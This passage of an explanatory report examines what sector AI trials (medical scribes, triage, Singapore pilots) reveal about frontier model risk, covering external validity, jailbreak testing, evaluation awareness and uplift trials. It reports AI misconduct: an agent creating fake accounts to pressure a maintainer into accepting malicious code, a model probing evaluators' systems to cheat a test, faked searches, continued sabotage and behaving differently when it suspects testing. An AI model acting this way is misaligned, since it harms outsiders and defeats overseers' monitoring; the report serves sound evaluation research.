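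At least one figure also seems to be wrong. The company reports that, with both safeguards on, 12% of notes had "other" drift. This figure apparently comes from the simulation, where only 10% of notes had drift of any kind.

The fix was the Shell, which TORTUS had developed before the trial. The trial provided evidence that the Shell also works on real consultations, and gave the company a platform for testing further changes. TORTUS now advertises the scribe as certified in Class IIa, a higher risk class, but does not say whether the Airlock contributed to the certification. The MHRA recommended updating its guidance on intended purpose to account for software whose behaviour can change.

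### Findings tied to one product

Some findings are useful mainly to the people who make or use the product. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. It uses a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude. The consulting firm SoftServe compared the application's output for about 100 old reports with answers from medical experts (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

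SoftServe checked eight extracted facts, such as the number of polyps, separately from the final recommendation. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same follow-up date. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would have counted these cases as successes, although the same mistake could change the date in another case.

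The suggested fixes were specific to this application. SoftServe proposed showing the original sentence next to each fact, giving the model more examples of medical abbreviations, and rejecting facts the model was unsure about. Extracting facts one at a time also appeared to be much more accurate than asking for all of them in one prompt. The error rates are confidential.

In the first phase of the AI Airlock, the company AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which answers medical questions. The product uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant passages in a trusted source, here the UK's official clinical guidelines, and bases its answer on them. It produced no hallucinations (invented statements) in answers to 436 questions, while a baseline model produced 23. This is a good result, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence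 level. The MHRA concluded that its guidance should encourage retrieval-augmented generation. The result applies only to this product and these questions, and another company's product could do much worse if its set of documents were incomplete.

Doctronic's system may have a weakness in its data. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that, compared with full health records, pharmacy dispensing records do not reliably include laboratory results or vital signs. For example, a patient's kidney function matters when renewing the diabetes drug metformin. A reviewing doctor who saw only the dispensing record could agree with the AI on a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out. A better language model would not solve this, because the information would still be missing.

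### Problems that recur across products

Other problems appeared in several products from different companies. Most of these problems concern how people test and supervise AI. They probably also occurred with different models, though the main Singapore report does not list the models behind the 17 applications.

Fourteen of the Singapore projects used a language model to grade the application's answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. Testers warned that these graders depend heavily on how their instructions are worded, and that it is hard to find out why they gave a particular grade. In the AI Airlock pilot, Philips used one language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another to judge summaries of reports. The MHRA worried about circularity, since a judge may share the errors of the model it judges. In the second phase, the MHRA concluded from NHS England's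 tool for summarising hospital stays that a language model is not sufficient as the only check.

Human graders can also be unreliable. Philips asked two radiologists to score 20 pairs of real and artificial reports. Their scores showed no significant agreement, and they tended to disagree on how professional the language in the real reports was (a correlation of −0.52). Philips suggested that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in using the scale. Either way, an automated grader calibrated against one expert may reflect that expert's taste.

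Testers in 13 of the 17 Singapore projects had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks were little help with questions about a company's own documents, and old records often needed new labels. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare errors.

A tester would need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the Singapore report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI incorrectly puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance.

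The TORTUS guardrail is the clearest example of differences between the laboratory and real use. The MHRA's expert committee concluded from it that companies relying on artificial or adversarial tests may prepare for situations that rarely occur and miss the variety of ordinary use. The Airlock provides only one direct comparison of this kind for a generative product, so nobody can say how large the difference usually is.

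**Weakening human review.** Most of the products rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. With the Shell on, about one statement in 90 in TORTUS's real notes lacked support, and workshop participants expected clinicians to read less carefully as they got used to a product that is nearly always right. The Airlock pilot provided some direct evidence for this concern. The company Newton's Tree monitored the use of AI in radiology at two hospitals, reviewed 180 reports and found a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital. Tiredness, time pressure and inexperience contributed.

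**Changes in the underlying model.** Companies in the Airlock pointed out that their products can change when an outside developer updates the model, even if the companies change nothing themselves. NHS England therefore included model changes in its draft plan for managing updates, with checks the tool must pass before a change goes ahead. In Singapore, three projects had trouble repeating their results because the same application gave different answers to the same question.

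### Who received the findings

There is no public record of any of these schemes passing a finding to the developer of the underlying model or to a body that assesses frontier models. A product company may have privately reported a fault to its model supplier, but the schemes do not appear to have required this.

The Singapore organisers never asked for the test results, so they could not have passed on much. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they planned to share the general lessons with the foundation's 200 member organisations and use them in its open-source testing software. The pilot also contributed to IMDA's voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and continues to match companies with testers (*Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026)).

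Singapore does have a channel to frontier assessors. The government announced the pilot alongside a joint testing report with Japan from the international network of AI safety institutes (MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*). But the two initiatives were separate, and the organisers did not include the network among the pilot's audiences.

The MHRA's findings go to people who write rules for medical devices, informing its own guidance and the national commission that is advising on how the UK should regulate AI in healthcare. The government has funded a third phase of the Airlock for three years from April 2026. In Utah, Doctronic reports to the state's AI office, which can require changes to the pilot. These are sensible recipients for findings about products, but nobody in these schemes is responsible for noticing if two hospitals find the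 same fault in the same model.

### The case for testing whole applications

The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for testing applications and not just models. First, the acceptable error rate depends on context, so a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented statements than an internal helpdesk. Second, an application is more complex than a model because it connects the model to databases, other software and working procedures, and each connection can fail.

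The trials support both reasons. Testing Claude alone could not have shown that the hospital's prompt asked for too many facts at once. A general benchmark would not have shown which requests an airport chatbot wrongly refuses, since that depends on what the airport wants it to answer.

Features that seem harmless on their own can also make a product riskier when combined. The health company Numan brought a weight-loss assistant to an Airlock workshop. Participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but began to see the product as a medical device when it also remembered a user's history and explained their blood results. This evidence comes from discussion rather than measurement, but it is a plausible reason to review the whole product regularly, as the MHRA suggests.

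The Singapore report advises testers of a whole application to examine its intermediate steps as well as its final output, as SoftServe did with the eight facts. This takes more time and requires access that some companies are reluctant to give. In four of the projects, testers lacked a detailed enough record of what happened inside the application.

### Companies that choose to take part

All these schemes are voluntary, and companies that expect to do badly have little reason to apply. The organisers then select from the applicants. Participants also control much of the testing. In Singapore, each company decided which risks mattered most. In the second phase of the Airlock, the MHRA helped to plan the tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results.

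The companies can also use their participation in advertising. TORTUS promotes the Shell on a page titled *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*. The main finding is evidence that scribes without a safeguard against hallucinations are risky, which benefits TORTUS because it sells a scribe with one. Philips's case study opens with a disclaimer that the results do not imply any deficiency in its products.

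As in the EU sandboxes, the participants are not a representative sample. TORTUS's 20% and Doctronic's 91% come from products whose makers were willing to open them to scrutiny, and the average for similar products could be quite different.

The objection applies less to unwelcome findings. TORTUS reported that one of its two safeguards had no significant effect in real use, and Philips published the disagreement between its radiologists. Neither company had an obvious reason to invent these problems. The objection also applies less to the shortage of test data. If the shortage held back companies that volunteered and had a specialist firm's help, it probably affects others at least as much.

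## What a field result shows about the risk of the underlying model

Suppose the hospital's trial of the triage assistant goes well. The assistant under-ranks 1.3% of the patients who need immediate care, and nobody gets dangerous output from it. The language model inside it also runs in many other products, and the model's developer has to judge whether it could contribute to a severe harm. How much the developer can learn from the hospital's result depends on the result's external validity, which is how well it holds for other people, settings, versions and tasks. None of the schemes in the earlier sections has publicly passed a result to a frontier assessor, so the best evidence comes from statistics and from recent studies by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

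### Carrying a failure rate to a new population

Failure rates usually differ between types of user. If testers know the rate for each type, they can calculate the rate for a different population with a standard formula:

target failure rate = Σ_z P(failure | z) × P∗(z)

Here z is a type of user, P(failure | z) is the failure rate for that type, P∗(z) is that type's share of the target population, and Σ_z is the sum over all types.

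In an invented example, the assistant ranks 1% of urgent patients too low when an experienced nurse types in the details and 4% when a new nurse does. Experienced nurses handle 90% of the patients in the test hospital, so the overall rate there is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. In a second hospital, new nurses handle half of the patients, so the expected rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%, which is above the 2% limit the seller and the first hospital agreed on.

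The calculation works only if the testers have observed every type of user in the target population. Suppose a third hospital lets some patients enter their own symptoms. Experienced nurses handle 70% of cases, new nurses 10% and patients 20%. The nurses contribute 1.1 percentage points to the failure rate. Nobody has tested the assistant with patients, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, and the total lies between 1.1% and 21.1%. A larger trial with nurses would not narrow this range.

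The failure rate for each type must also be the same in the new place. It could change if the second hospital kept its records in another format or used a different version of the model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested, under favourable conditions, how well failure rates measured before a model's release predict those in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools, and compared the results with the rates in real use after the newer model's release. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions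 were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

For one of these releases, GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than that assumption in 8 of 11.

The team also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used older OpenAI models for free. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic, so they were still of some use despite the change in users and topics. However, both groups were chatting with a general assistant. A forecast about all of a model's users based on nurses at a triage desk would have to account for a much larger difference.

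### Why determined misusers break the condition

The hospital's trial includes no attackers, who matter most in an assessment of misuse. Suppose that one in 100,000 users of the model wants to cause mass harm. Even if the model helped all of them, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. The assessor needs a separate failure rate for attackers and an estimate of how severe the harm could be, and the trial provides neither.

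Attackers also lack the stable failure rate that nurses might have. A nurse asks once and moves on to the next patient, but an attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to another product that uses the same model. The chance of success therefore depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A trial with ordinary users would probably have produced no jailbreaks in either generation, and so would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

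Testers can reduce the problem by including red teamers as a separate type of user, as ARIA does. The red teamers' results apply to attackers with similar skill, time and goals, but people who spend an afternoon trying to extract television spoilers poorly represent those who would spend months on a weapon.

Loss of control doesn't require an attacker, so a field trial's relevance to that risk depends on which tasks it covers rather than which users. In a triage trial, an assistant that only proposes an urgency category has few opportunities to act on its own. The trial doesn't cover the tasks of a coding agent with access to a company's network, which has many more such opportunities.

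### What a trial without failures can rule out

A field trial with no failures does not rule out risk, even for the users who took part. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When n is large, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

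The numbers below are illustrative. The first row is a hypothetical case in which each of ARIA's field testers had one conversation without a failure. The last column shows the probability that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would succeed at least once if the true failure rate were equal to the upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Attacker succeeds within 1,000 tries |
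|---|---|---|
| 19 | About 15% | Almost always |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | About 45% of the time |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1% of the time |

For the middle row, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1000 = 0.45. A failure rate below 0.06% would be excellent for most consumer products but would not reassure anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

The table assumes that all trials and tries are independent and have the same chance of failure, which is often untrue in field trials. If 5,000 conversations come from 100 nurses, and each nurse's conversations tend to go well or badly together, they may provide little more information than 100 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 3% instead of 0.06%. Attackers' tries aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the table implies, and one who keeps running into the same effective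 safeguard would succeed less often. The true failure rate may also be far below the upper limit, or even zero.

A larger sample helps only up to a point. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. In terms of the formula, testers would study the rare types intensively but give them their true, small weight. This method would not be enough if a new model could do something dangerous that nobody had asked older models to do.

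### Changes to the model and the product around it

A field result can also lose its value when the users stay the same but the technology changes, most obviously through a model update. In a test of whether models continue sabotage, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. A hospital that tested an assistant built on one of these models would know little about how the others behave.

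An update can introduce a new failure. The behavior OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

**Different tools and prompts.** Calculator hacking requires a browser, so a triage assistant without one could never show it. It was also where OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were furthest off. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these forecasts, reproducing the technical environment accurately mattered more than matching the mix of conversations.

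Triage is a weak test of a model's capabilities because nurses want an urgency category and have no reason to draw out the model's best performance. A model could get through a million triage conversations without giving a dangerous answer and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. If a nurse does get the model to do something with a casual question, though, a skilled attacker can probably get it to do the same.

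**Safeguards that belong to the product.** In the trial of the medical scribe TORTUS, the company's fact-checking software, Shell, more than halved the share of real notes that overstepped the product's role. An assessor who attributed the lower rate to the language model would underestimate the risk of using the same model in a product without such a check.

### What field results can show

The most useful findings for a frontier assessor are failures that nobody had listed in advance. Assessors start from threat scenarios, and they cannot write one for a behaviour they have not imagined. OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it appeared in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns a single behaviour that was fairly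 common and did little harm.

Field results also show how people use a model and how much they rely on it, which can help assessors improve tests they run elsewhere. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The institute based the questions on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

How much staff rely on AI also matters for safeguards, because many developers of AI agents expect a person to approve risky actions. Over-reliance at one of the Airlock's radiology hospitals suggests that staff might approve almost everything after a few weeks. If field tests show this, an assessor should give human approval less weight as a protection against loss of control.

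A field result can also prove that a failure is possible. This proof applies to other settings much more easily than a failure rate does, because it doesn't depend on the mix of users. If the triage assistant invents a blood test result even once, the claim that the model never invents test results is wrong, provided the assessor can show that the failure came from the model. One way to show this is to obtain the exact conversation and model version, replay the conversation many times without the seller's software, and then vary the wording. If the model still invents results, the problem is likely to affect other products.

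An accident at AISI shows how much a few failures can matter. In July 2026, the institute discovered that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). This caused no real-world harm and happened in only a small number of runs, but the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. These were capability tests rather than sector trials, but the agents had real internet access, which is why the failure could reach outsiders.

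### The dispute over field tests and capability tests

Some researchers believe that the field has put too much effort into testing models in isolation. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of its use, such as changes in how people work. They argue that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly measure outputs, usually through single questions and answers. Such tests can hardly show how people interpret an answer, act on it and change their habits over time. They propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks, with random assignment and blinding to reduce bias.

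Weidinger and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023. Greenberg and colleagues summarize it as a three-layer model that covers the usual tests of capability, interactions between people and AI, and effects on wider systems.

OpenAI's forecasts support part of this argument. One standard type of safety test uses "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. When misbehaviour rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance. The simulation based on ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12 of the 13. Challenging prompts therefore seem to be a poor guide to how often users will encounter a problem.

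*Reality Check* is a position paper without new trial data. It acknowledges that contextual research is slow and expensive, and that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically lead to conclusions about democracy or the economy. A more serious limitation for frontier assessment is that its proposal works best for harms that many people experience. Testers cannot recruit a representative sample of would-be terrorists, and no responsible tester would let an attack succeed to measure the consequences.

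Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before its release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that tests of the finished version could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

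The timing of sector tests is a strong argument against relying on them. A testing facility accepts nearly finished products, so it usually tests a model only after the developer has released it to customers. Monitoring after release, which the Code of Practice also requires, happens even later. The argument is weaker against field testing in general, since *Reality Check* recommends a controlled environment where testers can study a system before release.

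The two sides also agree more than their different emphases suggest. Apollo says that, for many risks, how a company monitors and handles its model matters as much as what the model is like. Schwartz and colleagues would call this context, although they are thinking of schools and hospitals rather than AI companies. Field methods can also work inside an AI company. Williams and colleagues applied their simulation to about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents, partly because internal use carries its own risks.

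Capability tests also have problems with external validity. The US standards institute's page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A model may find the answers instead of demonstrating the skill. AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. Even a high score achieved without cheating does not show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory, so researchers also run uplift trials.

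The evaluators have the better case for the most severe risks. Assessors need to estimate what a model can do before anyone uses it for harm, and only deliberate, skilled testing can provide that estimate. They should mostly use field evidence to raise it. Such evidence can reveal an unexpected failure or a safeguard that people ignore, but a year without incidents in a hospital is hardly a reason to lower the estimate. Harmful manipulation is an exception, because researchers might observe it directly in a field test.

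### Whether realistic settings help when models recognise tests

Field testing could also help because frontier models often recognise artificial tests, and a model that behaves differently in a test can mislead the people who run it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

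Recognising a test may also change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses the results of Anthropic's own audits. Investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

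Realistic inputs can make tests much harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as real use or as a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests. It did the same for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones based on real conversations. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A nurse's notes on a real patient contain no such clues, so sector trials avoid them without extra work. But a newer model might notice subtler differences.

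Agents are harder to deceive because they use tools, and the tools' responses must look real. The OpenAI team had another language model imitate the tools, then asked a GPT-5.4-based judge to pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated record. At first the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. After the team gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching program code and examples of past tool responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

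Even if testers know that a model has recognised a test, they cannot easily correct for it, because recognition can make the model behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of the test. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and reports that all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was about substantially improved its performance if the description was right and substantially worsened it if the description was wrong.

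Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a Google DeepMind finding that fits this explanation. Gemini behaved less ethically when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or hacking game, apparently because it treated misbehaving as the solution.

The effect can also change from one model version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put two Claude models in a setting that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a correction calculated for one version could be badly wrong for its successor.

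Experts can disagree about what an improvement in a model's behavior means. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers studied the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognized that they were being tested.

Realistic settings are less useful in tests of severe misuse. A request for help with a pathogen is unusual in any setting, so a model may identify it as a possible test even if everything around it looks authentic. The request would stand out among ordinary hospital conversations, for example, because nurses have no reason to make it.

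Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and that access let them act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that, before resuming its highest-risk tests, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. These measures are sensible, but a more restricted environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

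A model may not treat a real setting as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

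Testers may find it increasingly hard to tell whether a model has recognised a test, because they often look for signs in its written reasoning and models can now do more without writing anything down. According to ifeng's account of the AISI research, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

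Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same rule would suit sector tests. If the triage assistant ignores a nurse's instruction and its reasoning describes the patient as probably fictional, the hospital should still report the failure, because the model might draw the same conclusion about a real patient.

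## Human trials as a method for both kinds of assessment

A hospital's measurement methods may be useful to a frontier assessor even when its results are not. The clearest shared method is a trial that compares people's performance with and without an AI system. A hospital can run one to find out whether nurses make fewer errors with a triage assistant, and a frontier assessor can run one, called an uplift trial, to find out whether a model makes people better at something dangerous.

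### The parts of a trial

Researchers first recruit participants who resemble the people they want to draw conclusions about. For the triage assistant, these are working nurses. An uplift trial usually needs novices, so the researchers screen out anyone who already has the relevant skills.

Researchers then assign the AI at random, which they can do by person, shift or individual task. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group would attract people who like the technology, and they might also be younger or more skilled than the rest. Those without the AI form the control group, and what they are allowed to use instead determines what the trial measures. Nurses would follow the hospital's existing procedure, while novices would normally have internet access.

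The group with an AI and the group without one get the same task, and the researchers define success before the trial starts. Many also preregister the trial by depositing a dated plan with a registry, so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. Participants can't help knowing whether they have an AI, but the people who score the results can work without knowing which group each result came from.

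A human trial produces an effect size with a margin of error. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 10% with it, the difference is 5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with the model by the odds without it. Here the odds rise from 5:95 to 10:90, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. When a trial with low power finds no difference, the effect may be absent or the trial may have missed it.

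### Why rare successes need large trials

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The two z values depend on how many false alarms the researchers will tolerate and how much power they want. For the common choice of a 5% significance level and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the researchers need

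n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 431

people in each group, or over 860 in total. The model doubles the success rate in every row below, but the trial has to be much larger when success is rare:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

This is a particular problem for uplift trials, because novices nearly always fail at the tasks that matter most. Researchers can get more information from each person by scoring the work on a scale or counting the steps completed, but then they have to argue that a better score or an extra step would make an attack more likely.

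### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The largest trial described here resembles the triage example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. Doctors had set the correct answers in advance.

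Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

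Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. Some models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios people found hard.

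OpenAI, by contrast, did predict misbehaviour from simulated conversations. The results probably differ because OpenAI kept the real users' messages and simulated only the model's reply and its tools, whereas Bean and colleagues simulated the user. Current language models may be better at playing a patient than GPT-4o was, but somebody would have to check this against real people.

### Software developers who would not work without AI

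*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. The trial took place in early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

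Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but the margins of error for both estimates include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

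Surveys don't need a willing control group, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the first trial showed can be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

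### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct test of uplift took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for the research organisation Active Site (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The control group had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

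The researchers took several steps to keep the scoring blind. Participants worked under invented names, two couriers with no part in the scoring collected their samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

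Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants with access to the models got further in most parts of the work, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result, but it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

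In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that flawed plans, often based on bad advice from the model, helped explain the result. Some readers had taken the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. In one task, participants had to make a plan on a computer before doing any practical work. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original data implied.

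According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. An assessor should therefore not cite the 2025 result as reassurance about a current model. The reanalysis also shows that researchers can easily keep an old trial useful by putting its saved questions to each new model, although this doesn't show what the novices would have done with the better answers.

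The value of these records lends some support to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with volunteers. It concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense. The paper argues that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers need one when they decide whether to release a model, and a description without a control group cannot show how many participants would have succeeded without AI.

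### Trials on paper and on a computer

Uplift looks much larger when the whole task happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with the internet alone. That figure is an odds ratio, and adjusted accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. Earlier models showed less effect even on planning tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people that found at most a mild and non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

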